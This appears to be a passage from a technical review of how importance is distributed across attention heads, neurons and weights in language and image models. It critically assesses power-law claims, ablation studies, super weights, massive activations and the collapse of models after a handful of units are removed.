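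Maiorca and colleagues also show that a head's share can be stable and still be a poor guide to how many stored tokens the head needs. To save memory, engineers discard some of the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens, and they must decide how many each head may keep. The paper tested two allocations, each based on a fixed profile of the heads. Allocating memory in proportion to each head's attention during ordinary reading worked worse than the baseline method. Using attention measured while the model repeated the text worked much better, because it identified the heads that needed their stored tokens. With Qwen3-8B's store reduced to a sixteenth of its size, the score on a long-text benchmark rose from 46.5 to 73.3, compared with 95.4 without compression.

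### No tested tail

None of these pruning, ablation and attention studies, which are the best-known work on heads, reports fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to head importance and testing it against other distributions. Such a test may exist elsewhere. The results support the claim that importance is concentrated, more strongly for particular tasks than for a model's overall performance, but they don't settle the other two claims.

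The Shapley-type scores for TinyLlama in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* are closer to the data a test would need. They cover 704 heads and partly account for redundancy, so they can provide more information than single ablations about how concentrated the credit is. But the top fifth would contain only about 140 scores, so an estimated tail exponent of 1.5 would have a standard error of 0.13. That is precise enough for a rough estimate, but probably not for distinguishing a power law from a log-normal distribution. The scores are also approximated using only pairs of heads, which could distort the shape of their distribution.

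OPT-66B has enough heads for a better attempt. The top fifth of its 4,608 heads would give about 920 scores and a standard error of 0.05. The test would need to check the existing gradient scores by ablation, at least for the highest-ranked heads. It would also need to allow for differences between layers, because the important heads are mostly in the middle of the network. Each layer has only 72 heads, too few to test its tail separately.

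## Does the influence of neurons follow a power law?

Most models have too few attention heads to test for a power law, but they have plenty of neurons. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and 98,304 MLP neurons. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 neurons, so even one layer provides enough scores for a reasonable test. Several 2025 papers by Jing Liu and co-workers on how language models predict rare tokens make the most explicit claim that neurons' influence follows a power law.

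### Ablating the last MLP

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, studied Pythia and GPT-2 models with between 70 million and 1.5 billion weights. They looked only at the last MLP, because its output feeds directly into the scores for the next token. They ablated its neurons one at a time, replacing each neuron's output with its mean:

$$\tilde x^{(i)} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\, w^{(i)}$$

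Here $x$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $n_i$ is the neuron's output on the current token, $\bar n_i$ is its average output, and $w^{(i)}$ is the fixed vector that the neuron scales by $n_i$ and adds to the stream.

The text was a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. Liu and colleagues kept only tokens below the 50th percentile of frequency in the training data and, among those, only correctly spelled English words. They then calculated the average size of the change in loss:

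$$\mathrm{Influence}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\tilde x^{(i)}) - L(x)\big|$$

No attention head or MLP comes after this layer, so only the final normalisation can compensate for a missing neuron. Self-repair therefore distorts these scores less than those of earlier components.

However, influence is not quite the same as importance. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so a neuron can have high influence even if removing it would leave the average loss unchanged. The most influential neurons include some that promote rare tokens and some that suppress them. A neuron could also rank high by raising or lowering the probability of all rare tokens together, without storing anything about a particular word.

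### Three parts of the ranking

Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by influence, plotted influence against rank with both axes logarithmic, and divided the curve into three parts. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% of neurons form a "plateau" of very high influence. The next 11% or so follow a power law, and the influence of the remaining 87.4% falls away faster than a power law would. In the middle part,

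$$\log \mathrm{Influence} \approx -\kappa \log(\mathrm{rank}) + \beta$$

where $\kappa$ is the slope of the line. The tail exponent is $1/\kappa$, so a steeper line means a heavier tail.

To find the boundaries, the researchers estimated the slope at each rank by comparing a neuron with the one about 2.7 times further down the ranking. They then used an algorithm to find points where the slope changed abruptly, and checked the results by eye. The slope was roughly constant between log ranks of 2 and 5, or from about the 7th neuron to the 148th, which is only a 20-fold range. The paper gives no value for $\kappa$ and no goodness-of-fit test.

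The percentages also don't match the ranks. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the top two groups would contain about 516 neurons, not 148. The plots may show different models, but it is still unclear how much of the ranking the power law covers.

"Plateau" is a misleading name for the top group, because its neurons must be even more unequal in influence than a power law predicts. With a slope of 1.84, which a later paper reports for common tokens, the power-law line makes the first neuron about 69 times as influential as the tenth. If the top ten neurons were equally influential and all lay above the line, the tenth would be the farthest above it. Liu and colleagues instead report the largest deviations at the very top, so the curve there must be steeper overall than the power law.

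### How the top group appears during training

The Pythia models come with saved checkpoints from different stages of training, so Liu and colleagues could follow how the ranking changed. They measured how far each neuron lay above the line fitted to the middle of the ranking:

$$\delta(r) = \log \mathrm{Influence}(r) - \big(-\kappa \log r + \beta\big)$$

At an early checkpoint, $\delta$ was close to zero from the top neuron down to about the 55th, so a single power law described them all. Later in training, the top four or so had risen above the power law, and by the late checkpoints the top 20 had. Liu and colleagues conjecture that one process produces the power law and a second then lifts a small subset of the neurons that follow it.

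The measurements are consistent with this, but they don't show that there are two processes. The deviation is measured relative to the middle of the ranking, so it could also grow if the line through the middle neurons became flatter while the top neurons stayed the same. Liu and colleagues did not intervene in training to test what causes the change.

They also suggested that the boundary between the power law and the rapid decay might be a second-order phase transition, the physics term for a change such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up. Their evidence was that the slope of the curve was continuous at the boundary while its rate of change seemed to jump. This is weak evidence, because a smooth curve with a sharp bend looks much the same when its slope is estimated from a finite list of neurons. A neuron's rank also isn't a condition of the whole system that one can vary,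 as temperature is.

### What the later papers changed

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, repeated the analysis with a narrower definition of rare tokens and added a comparison with common ones. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, made a similar comparison in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. The table shows how the main claims differ.

| | *Emergent Specialization* | *Distributed Specialization* | *No Clustering, No Routing* |
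|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, English words only | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | Below the 50th percentile |
| Top group | 1.7% of neurons | About 1% | Top 15–20 neurons |
| Slope $\kappa$ | Not given | Not given | 1.84 ± 0.12, for common tokens |
| Common tokens | Not compared | Power law, no plateau | Power law, no plateau |
| Phase transition | Suggested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
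| Modularity (random neurons) | Not measured | 0.27–0.39 (0.15–0.19) | 0.03–0.11 (0.04–0.09) |

All three papers keep the three-part ranking for rare tokens. The change in the definition of "rare" matters because *Distributed Specialization* leaves out the very rarest tokens, which gave unstable and inconsistent results. It reports that the pattern stayed qualitatively the same at several other percentile cutoffs. The definition in *No Clustering, No Routing* is less clear because its appendix gives different thresholds, with rare tokens occurring fewer than 100 times in a large text collection and common ones more than 10,000 times.

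Liu describes the ranking for common tokens as a pure power law, but a conference abstract with the same main title as the second paper, *Distributed Specialization*, reports both a power-law part and a rapid decay. The difference matters because, in the abstract's version, the power law would describe only part of the layer instead of all of it.

### Scattered or modular?

The later papers also examine whether the most influential neurons form a module. Neurons in a layer have no physical location, and reordering them doesn't change what the network does. "Scattered" therefore means that the neurons don't divide into groups whose members tend to be active together.

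Liu built a graph in which each neuron is a point and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the correlation between their activities. An algorithm then divides the neurons into groups in the way that maximises a score called modularity:

$$Q = \sum_{g}\left(\frac{W_g}{W} - \frac{S_g^2}{4W^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the groups $g$. $W$ is the total strength of all connections, and $W_g$ is the strength of those inside group $g$. $S_g$ is each neuron's total connection strength, summed over the neurons in the group. $Q$ is the share of connection strength that falls within groups, minus the share expected by chance. Liu used a version that treats positive and negative correlations separately. Since the algorithm looks for the best division, it usually finds a positive $Q$ even among unrelated neurons, so $Q$ is only meaningful when compared with its value for randomly chosen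 neurons.

Liu found that the top neurons had a modularity of 0.03 to 0.05 in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.04 for random neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the top neurons had 0.07 to 0.11 and random neurons had 0.09. None of the differences was statistically significant. The conference abstract gives nearly the same figures, 0.05 to 0.11 for top neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random ones.

*Distributed Specialization* reaches the same conclusion, but its results provide much weaker support. In all five models, the top neurons' modularity was 1.5 to 2.5 times that of random neurons. The difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B, and the paper treats the results as inconsistent. But if each difference were equally likely to go either way, the top neurons would have the higher modularity in all five models only one time in 32. The two papers measured connections differently, one by correlation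 and the other by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. This may explain why their values of $Q$ differ, but it doesn't settle whether the neurons are scattered.

The papers agree more that the top neurons vary together to some extent. In *Distributed Specialization*, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activity was 72% to 81% of the number of neurons for the top neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random neurons. The papers also found no attention heads that specialize in supplying these neurons. In Liu's experiments, ablating the most influential head reduced the neurons' activity by about 8%, while ablating a random head reduced it by about 7% and ablating all heads in a layer reduced it by 42% to 45%.

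The shape of the tail does not directly depend on whether the neurons are scattered. Their ranking by influence would look the same whether a few exceptional neurons belonged to one module or to none.

### Testing the power law

The only exponent in these papers is Liu's slope of 1.84 for common tokens, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. It corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.54. This is a very heavy tail, since any exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite mean. If the power law held up to the top of the ranking, one neuron would account for about 55% of the layer's total influence, and the top ten would account for 91%. Liu nevertheless interprets the fit as a sign that the work on common tokens is spread across many neurons, which is the opposite of what the slope implies.

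The line may not describe the top of the ranking at all. Liu reports that 95% of the neurons lie within 0.1 of it on a logarithmic scale. In Pythia-410M, the other 5% are about 200 neurons. These could be the top 200, which would hold 99% of the influence under this power law.

The bottom of the ranking also looks doubtful. With a slope of 1.84, the first of 4,096 neurons would be about 4 million times as influential as the last. If ablating the first changed the loss by 1, ablating the last would change it by about 0.0000002, which is about the size of the rounding error for a loss of 3 in 32-bit arithmetic. Averaging absolute values doesn't remove these errors, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. So either the law breaks down before the end of the ranking, as the conference abstract reports, or the smallest scores are mostly noise.

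A slope near 1.84 would still be good evidence of a heavy tail. If influence followed an exponential distribution, the slope in a layer of 4,096 neurons would be only about 0.16 at rank 7 and 0.30 at rank 148. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not change these slopes, because it only moves the line up or down.

A log-normal distribution is much harder to exclude. For a log-normal with width $\sigma$, the slope at rank $r$ among $n$ neurons is

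$$-\frac{d\ln x_r}{d\ln r} = \sigma\,\frac{r/n}{\varphi(z_r)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $z_r$ is the point on it that a fraction $r/n$ of the values exceed. With 4,096 neurons, the slope is $0.31\sigma$ at rank 7 and $0.46\sigma$ at rank 148. This change is gradual enough that a straight line through those ranks would have an $R^2$ above 0.99. The slope then steepens to $1.25\sigma$ halfway down the ranking and $5.1\sigma$ nine tenths of the way down. A single log-normal distribution therefore produces both a nearly straight middle and a rapid decay, with no boundary between two kinds of neuron.

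The top group is harder to explain with a log-normal, because a log-normal's curve flattens towards the top. The highest-ranked neurons should therefore fall below the extended line, but the papers report them above it. Some of this could be chance, since the highest scores vary widely even in a perfect power law. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the score at rank $r$ is about $\kappa/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.48 at rank 15 for a slope of 1.84. Liu reports deviations above 0.5 for the top 15 to 20 neurons, which would not be remarkable in a single model. But *Distributed Specialization* found such a group in six models, three from each family, which is harder to attribute to chance.

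If the top group is real, it is evidence against a pure power law as well as a log-normal, and suggests that a few exceptional neurons depart from an otherwise smooth distribution. Conjecture found a similar pattern in the weights of the Pythia models, where a few outliers were too large even for the fitted power law.

A similar three-part curve appears in data that have nothing to do with specialised neurons. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) ranked the probabilities that Llama 3.1 gave to possible next tokens in passages from *Hamlet*. The top five or so were often far more probable than the rest. From rank 6 to about 100,000, the probabilities roughly followed a line with a slope of about 1.8 and an average $R^2$ of 0.923, and after that they dropped quickly. These numbers are close to Liu's, probably by coincidence. A three-part curve with an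 $R^2$ this high can therefore arise without any division of labour between neurons, and even without a power law. If the model's logits followed a bell curve, for example, the probabilities would be log-normal.

The data for a proper test already exist. About 500 neurons in the upper part of one layer would give the tail exponent a standard error of around 4%, if a power law held there, and a likelihood-ratio test could compare the power law with a log-normal. None of these papers reports such a comparison. They also cover only the last MLP, whose neurons act almost directly on the output, so there is no strong reason to expect the same distribution in the other layers. The three-part ranking applies only to rare tokens. The evidence supports a concentrated distribution of influence in this layer and suggests a heavy tail, but it doesn't establish a power law.

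### Neurons that are often active

*PowerInfer* (2023), which describes a system for running large language models on a home computer, also reports a power law in how often neurons are active. It calls neurons that are active on most inputs "hot" and the rest, whose activity depends on the input, "cold". The system uses this distinction to decide where to store neurons. Cold neurons made up 74% of neurons in OPT-30B, 57% in a version of LLaMA2-70B with an activation function that often outputs exactly zero, and 31% in a version with a smoother function.

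The hot group is therefore a minority of neurons in two of the models and 69% of them in the third. The groups were stable, as the top 20% of neurons on different tasks overlapped by more than 90%. But the share of tokens on which a neuron is active can't exceed 1, so the distribution of this share has no heavy tail. The same is true of the gate scores of attention heads.

The pattern doesn't appear in every model. *ReLU$^2$ Wins* (2024) found no clear group of hot neurons in models with 1 billion weights, but did find one in some layers of models with about 7 billion. It suggests that the smaller models may not be large enough to have such a group, but leaves the question open.

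As with attention heads, a neuron's activity is a poor measure of its influence. A neuron that is active on only one token in a thousand may be essential for that token.

### Heavy hitters

The size of a neuron's output is a somewhat better guide. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *FFSplit*, a different group from the one that studied rare tokens, ranked the neurons in each layer of BERT-Base by the size of their output over a training set. They call the largest ones heavy hitters. The reason for using size is that removing neuron $j$ changes the MLP's output by exactly that neuron's contribution, and the total squared change is

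$$\lVert a_j \rVert^2 \,\lVert v_j \rVert^2$$

where $a_j$ lists the neuron's activity on every token and $v_j$ is the vector it writes. This is an exact measure of how much the MLP's output changes, but not of how much the model's predictions do, because later layers may ignore the change or correct it.

To test whether the heavy hitters mattered, the researchers removed the top 3% of neurons from every layer and, separately, the bottom 3%. Removing the top 3% reduced accuracy much more. BERT-Base has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, so each test removed about 1,100 neurons at once. The experiment shows that output size is related to importance, but not how unequal the heavy hitters are among themselves. Comparing the top with the bottom also maximizes the contrast, so removing a random 3% would better show how exceptional the top group is.

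*FFSplit* describes the distribution of neurons' output sizes as "long-tailed" from a plot, without fitting any distribution. It then uses the ranking by output size to compress models. In one experiment, the researchers kept the top 25% of neurons in BERT-Base intact, simplified the rest, and briefly retrained the model. The average score on seven language tasks fell from 81.4 to 81.1. When they simplified all the neurons equally to reach the same total size, it fell to 79.8. For BERT-Large, the score fell from 83.5 to 82.5 when the top neurons were kept intact, and to 78.4 when all the neurons were simplified equally.

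The advantage was less clear for newer models. Simple rounding of OPT-1.3B's weights to 3 bits each raised its perplexity from 14.62 to 207.4. Giving the heavy hitters 8 bits reduced this to 81.4 but also used more memory. With AWQ, a more careful rounding method, protecting the heavy hitters lowered perplexity only from 18.53 to 18.33. Better rounding could therefore also have prevented most of the damage that protection prevented.

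All of this is evidence that influence is concentrated in a minority of neurons. An engineer can benefit from treating a quarter of the neurons differently from the rest, whether or not the most extreme neurons form a heavy tail.

### Shapley values in image networks

Ablating neurons one at a time or ranking them by size ignores redundancy, which Shapley values partly account for. The most dramatic results come from Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Ghorbani and Zou removed its filters, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. Removing the top 10 of 17,216 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 at random made no difference. Removing the top 30, or 0.17% of the filters, reduced accuracy to chance.

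A few filters are indispensable, perhaps partly because of where they are. The 100 highest-scoring filters were mostly in the early layers, and the first layer of Inception-v3 has only 32 filters. Later layers receive only what passes through those 32, so losing one can affect every category. The same network also had filters that mattered for only one category. Removing 40 of the filters that contributed most to recognising one category, such as zebras, made the network much worse at recognising that category but left its overall accuracy unchanged.

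The choice of measure changed the ranking considerably. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by how much they helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for ordinary accuracy. Removing the 16 filters that helped the attacker most lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a new attack.

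Training with dropout, which randomly switches off filters, made a network less dependent on its top filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to identify gender from photographs of faces, one with dropout and one without. With dropout, the Shapley values were closer to zero and removing the top filters did less damage at first, but removing the top 30 still made the network useless.

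These experiments are strong evidence of concentration, but they are not suitable for testing a power law. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so Shapley values based on it can't have an unlimited tail. A test of the tail would also need to measure the largest values more precisely than those near the top-100 cutoff, but the sampling method can do the reverse because it stops measuring a filter once it is clearly in the top 100.

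### How training changes the distribution of work

Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how evenly influence is spread across a network's neurons, and found that the spread depended on how the network was trained. Their networks recognised handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of up to 200 neurons. They trained one version with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), one with a penalty on their squares (L2), and one with no penalty, repeating the training ten times for each.

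In the networks of 200 neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing when the networks had been trained with a weight penalty, and the effect was stronger with L1. Without a penalty, accuracy was still about 50%. Removing the other 160 neurons did not reduce the accuracy of the networks trained with a penalty, and slightly reduced the accuracy of those trained without one. A penalty shrinks weights that contribute little, so the network relies on a few hubs that help to recognise several digits.

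Their entropy index, which is higher when influence is spread more evenly across neurons, fell as the networks grew, and it fell faster with a penalty. The number of neurons alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because the index would rise with the number of neurons if the scores came from the same exponential distribution at every size. The index also depended on the task. It was higher for the digit 9 than for the digit 1, which is nearly a straight line.

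These results show that networks don't always rely on a few dominant neurons, and don't always spread the work evenly. They don't show the shape of the tail, because a network with 40 equally useful neurons and 160 useless ones would give much the same result when the researchers removed each group.

Dixit and colleagues also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight separate MLPs, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Each layer uses two of them for each token. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on arithmetic, language identification and factual questions by 16%, from an initial 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had no significant effect.

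On school maths problems, where the model originally scored about 65%, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-contributing expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. An expert contains thousands of neurons, so these results are only weak evidence about the importance of individual neurons. With only 256 experts, a test for a power law would also have too little data, as it would with attention heads.

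## Why does removing a handful of neurons, or one weight, break some models?

Removing one weight can stop a language model with billions of weights from producing sensible text, and researchers have disabled models ten times larger by switching off three neurons. Nearly all of the experiments set the units to zero, which can do great damage even if a unit's output carries no information about the text. The damage therefore doesn't prove that a few units do most of the work, though people often take it as proof.

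### One weight in Llama-7B

The best-known case comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They looked at the matrix through which an MLP's neurons write to the residual stream. What the MLP writes at position $i$ in dimension $j$ of the stream is

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the output of neuron $k$ and the weight $W_{jk}$ sets how strongly that neuron affects that dimension. If one neuron's output and one of its weights are both far larger than the others, their product makes up almost the whole sum. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a single prompt and looked for a layer with a spike in both $X$ and $Y$. The position of the spike in $X$ gives $k$, and the position in $Y$ gives $j$. They then removed that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared.

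They call these weights super weights. Most of the models had no more than three. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had six, all in two neurons that write to the same three dimensions. Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, has one, in its third layer. The table shows the effect of removing it.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
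| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | 0 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 | 5.36 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 | 0.07 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 | 4.85 |

Removing the super weight did almost 80 times as much damage as removing the 7,000 other weights together, although some of those were larger. Yu and colleagues chose the 7,000 by size, not importance, so this comparison doesn't show how much more important the super weight is than the second most important weight.

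Removing the super weight made the model more likely to predict common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the spike in $Y$. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, the residual stream at a middle layer contains about 40,000 numbers, which the paper calls activations. Their median size is about 0.2, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands. These large activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

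LLaMA2-13B has only two massive activations, both at the first token. Their sizes are 1,264 and 781, and the next largest activation is 51. This gap is too large for a single power law. Activations ranked 3 to 100 fall from 51 to 16.6, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 3. If all the activations were independent and followed that power law, the second largest would be at least 15 times the third in fewer than one in a million samples. The massive activations therefore look like a separate group rather than the far end of a smooth tail, but their size doesn't show how important they are to the model.

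Sun and colleagues measured the importance of massive activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the network run normally. Setting the two in LLaMA2-13B to zero raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 4.88 to 5,729. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four to zero made perplexity infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the massive activations with their average values over 100 other texts. Perplexity was the same as in the intact models, 4.88 in the larger one and 5.47 in the smaller. In LLaMA2-13B, the two activations together therefore have an importance of 7.07 under zero ablation and about zero under mean ablation. The model's performance depends on these activations being present, but not on their varying with the text. They work like a bias, a fixed number that a network adds regardless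 of its input.

### From one weight to every token

These findings suggest an explanation for how the loss of one weight can affect the whole text:

1. At the first token, a neuron in an early layer has an unusually large output. The super weight multiplies it and creates a massive activation in one dimension of the stream.
2. Later blocks add to the stream without replacing it, so the massive activation remains there.
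3. Before each block, the model divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. At the first token, the massive activations make up nearly all of this length, so the normalised vector hardly depends on the text.
4. Attention heads compute a key from this nearly fixed vector. The key attracts their attention, which makes the token an attention sink, where a head can put attention it has no use for.
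5. Without the massive activation, these heads attend to ordinary tokens instead and add unwanted information at every position. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight reduced the massive activation in Llama-7B by 75%. The super weights write to dimension 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and dimension 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in both of these dimensions, and in a second dimension of each model that the list of super weights doesn't account for. *House of Cards* (2024) also traces massive activations in Llama-3-8B to the neurons inside an MLP, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their origin to one layer.

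The evidence for the next three steps comes mostly from measurement. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in the second layer and stay nearly constant until the 30th. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that the vector at the affected token is highly consistent across layers and inputs. Sun and colleagues saw attention concentrate on the affected tokens only in the layers after the massive activations appear. They also trained models whose attention heads had an extra learned key and value to attend to, and these models did not develop massive activations. This suggests that massive activations serve to give heads a fixed place to attend.

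The fifth step has the weakest support. A direct test would remove the super weight and restore only the attention pattern. Yu and colleagues ran a less specific test, removing the super weight and restoring the massive activation to its original size (last row of the table above). If the weight mattered only because of this activation, the model should have recovered completely. Instead, it regained about 42% of the average accuracy it had lost, and the rise in loss shrank by only about 10%. The super weight must therefore also matter in some other way, perhaps through its smaller effects on the other tokens.

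Even the 42% may be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the published accuracy after the restoration matches the intact model's to two decimal places, while the scores on the other five remain far below the intact model's. The matching scores could be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is 31%.

### A replication on ten models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether super weights depend on the prompt used to find them. They ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B, an open model, and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. The same nine weights did so for every passage, so they don't depend on the prompt.

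They also set weights to zero in ten models. In five, they zeroed the weights at positions Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five models collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-1B rose from 13 to about 48,000, and those of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became infinite. The list in the 2024 paper doesn't include Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear where its three positions came from. In the other five models, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect.

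Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage doesn't occur in all language models. Their experiment can't show this, because the weights were chosen by different methods in the harmed and unharmed models. The five unharmed models might have no super weights, or their super weights might not be among their two largest weights. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the super weight in Llama-7B isn't its largest weight. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.20, did no harm, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83. Searching the same five models for activation spikes could separate the two explanations.

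Two of the five unharmed models collapse when researchers choose what to remove differently. Removing 11 neurons breaks Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and removing 90 breaks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models therefore depend on a small set of units that the search by weight size missed, though this doesn't prove that either depends on a single weight.

### Neurons that fail together

The figure of 11 neurons comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, in which Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by the average change in each neuron's output. They then set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

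Like the other studies of collapse, this one uses "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include a single output of any weight matrix. Most of the critical neurons are single numbers in the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream. The studies also count neurons very differently. Qin and colleagues' percentages imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, while another group counts 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture. The number removed is therefore more informative than the percentage.

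The number of neurons that had to be removed to cause collapse ranged from 3 to 45. Removing three was enough in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, where perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400, and in Gemma-7B, where it rose to $6 \times 10^{21}$. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 neurons raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101, so "collapse" covers a wide range of damage.

For two small models, Qin and colleagues also removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

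| Neurons removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 0.24–0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 |

The four single scores add up to 0.09, and removing the neurons together does about 126 times that much damage. Each neuron scores only 0.01 to 0.03 under single ablation, so the four might not stand out in a ranking by that measure. From the results for all the combinations, we can also calculate a Shapley value for each neuron within this group of four, with the rest of the network intact. These values are between 2.8 and 2.9, so the four neurons share the damage almost equally, and each scores roughly 90 to 260 times as high as it does under single ablation.

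Sudden joint collapse is a serious problem for any attempt to find the shape of a distribution by removing units one at a time. The largest scores determine the tail, but some units that should have the largest scores may instead rank near the middle because other units can substitute for them. A fitted exponent would then describe only the units that have no substitutes. Measuring each single score more accurately would not help, as with the backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied.

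Normalisation may explain why the damage is so sudden. Suppose the vector at the first token has two massive activations of 1,000 each, and all its other numbers together have a length of 30. Removing one massive activation shortens the vector from about 1,414 to 1,000, so after normalisation the ordinary numbers are only 1.4 times as large as before. Removing both shortens it to 30, which makes the ordinary numbers 47 times as large as they were originally. Later layers would receive an almost normal vector until the last massive activation disappeared. Qin and colleagues don't test this explanation. They argue that the critical neurons are not just numerical outliers, because the results are the same at three levels of arithmetic precision. This rules out rounding errors, but a massive activation would have the same effect at any precision.

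### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are highly active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and recorded the average size of each neuron's output while the model wrote its answers. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their part of the network for all four prompts. Then they set a growing share of these to zero until the model failed, and called the resulting set keystone neurons.

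The set of keystone neurons contained 30 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 126 in Qwen3-8B and 11,483 in a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights. Different prompts on the same four subjects gave sets that overlapped by 74% to 97% on average. In seven representative models, removing the keystone neurons lowered accuracy to zero on all four kinds of test. Removing the same number of random neurons usually lowered accuracy much less, although in Qwen3-8B it still reduced accuracy on a maths test from 94% to 64%.

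One of the tests is multiple choice, and guessing would score well above zero, so the models had apparently stopped giving usable answers. Perplexity sometimes rose only slightly. In Qwen3-8B, it went from 15.7 to 19.5 on web text, a rise in loss of 0.22, while accuracy on every test fell to zero. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite pattern in OLMo-7B, where removing two super weights multiplied perplexity by about 4,400 but lowered accuracy on a four-option science test only from 73% to 61%.

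The tests measure different things. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when the preceding text is correct. A model writing an answer has to continue from its own earlier tokens, so its errors can accumulate. In a multiple-choice test scored by perplexity, like the one used for OLMo-7B, the model only has to give the right option a lower perplexity than the others.

Ji and colleagues also tried training only the keystone neurons' weights. Training them on 10,000 maths problems raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on a maths test from 23.6% to 29.8%, while training all of the model's weights raised it to 25.0%. Subramanian and colleagues found that training only super weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science test from 61% to about 25%, the same as guessing, while training an equal number of random weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. These results are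 compatible, because one study trained all the weights of each chosen neuron and the other trained isolated weights. Together, they show that the importance of units under ablation doesn't predict whether training only those units will improve the model.

### Five neurons or 1,200

The number of neurons that must be removed to make a model collapse can also depend on how researchers rank them. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They showed each model photographs of ten kinds of object, ranked its neurons, and set them to zero in that order until the model's text became meaningless.

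Removing five neurons inside the MLPs was enough to break LLaVA for every kind of object, after which it produced only end-of-text tokens. Breaking InstructBLIP required removing 1,200 neurons for cars and 10,600 for trains. LLaVA could still write fluently after damage to the parts that process images, and it lost the ability to describe the picture only after losing at least 61% of the neurons connecting the image to the language model, or 17% of those in the image encoder.

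A difference in ranking methods may explain why InstructBLIP appears hundreds of times more robust than LLaVA. Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons in LLaVA by activity alone and those in InstructBLIP by activity multiplied by gradient. Both models use versions of Vicuna, a language model derived from Llama, so a real difference that large would be surprising. If InstructBLIP also had five critical neurons but a poor ranking placed the last of them 1,200th, the researchers would have to remove 1,195 harmless neurons to reach it. Ranking the neurons in both models both ways would show whether the method explains the difference.

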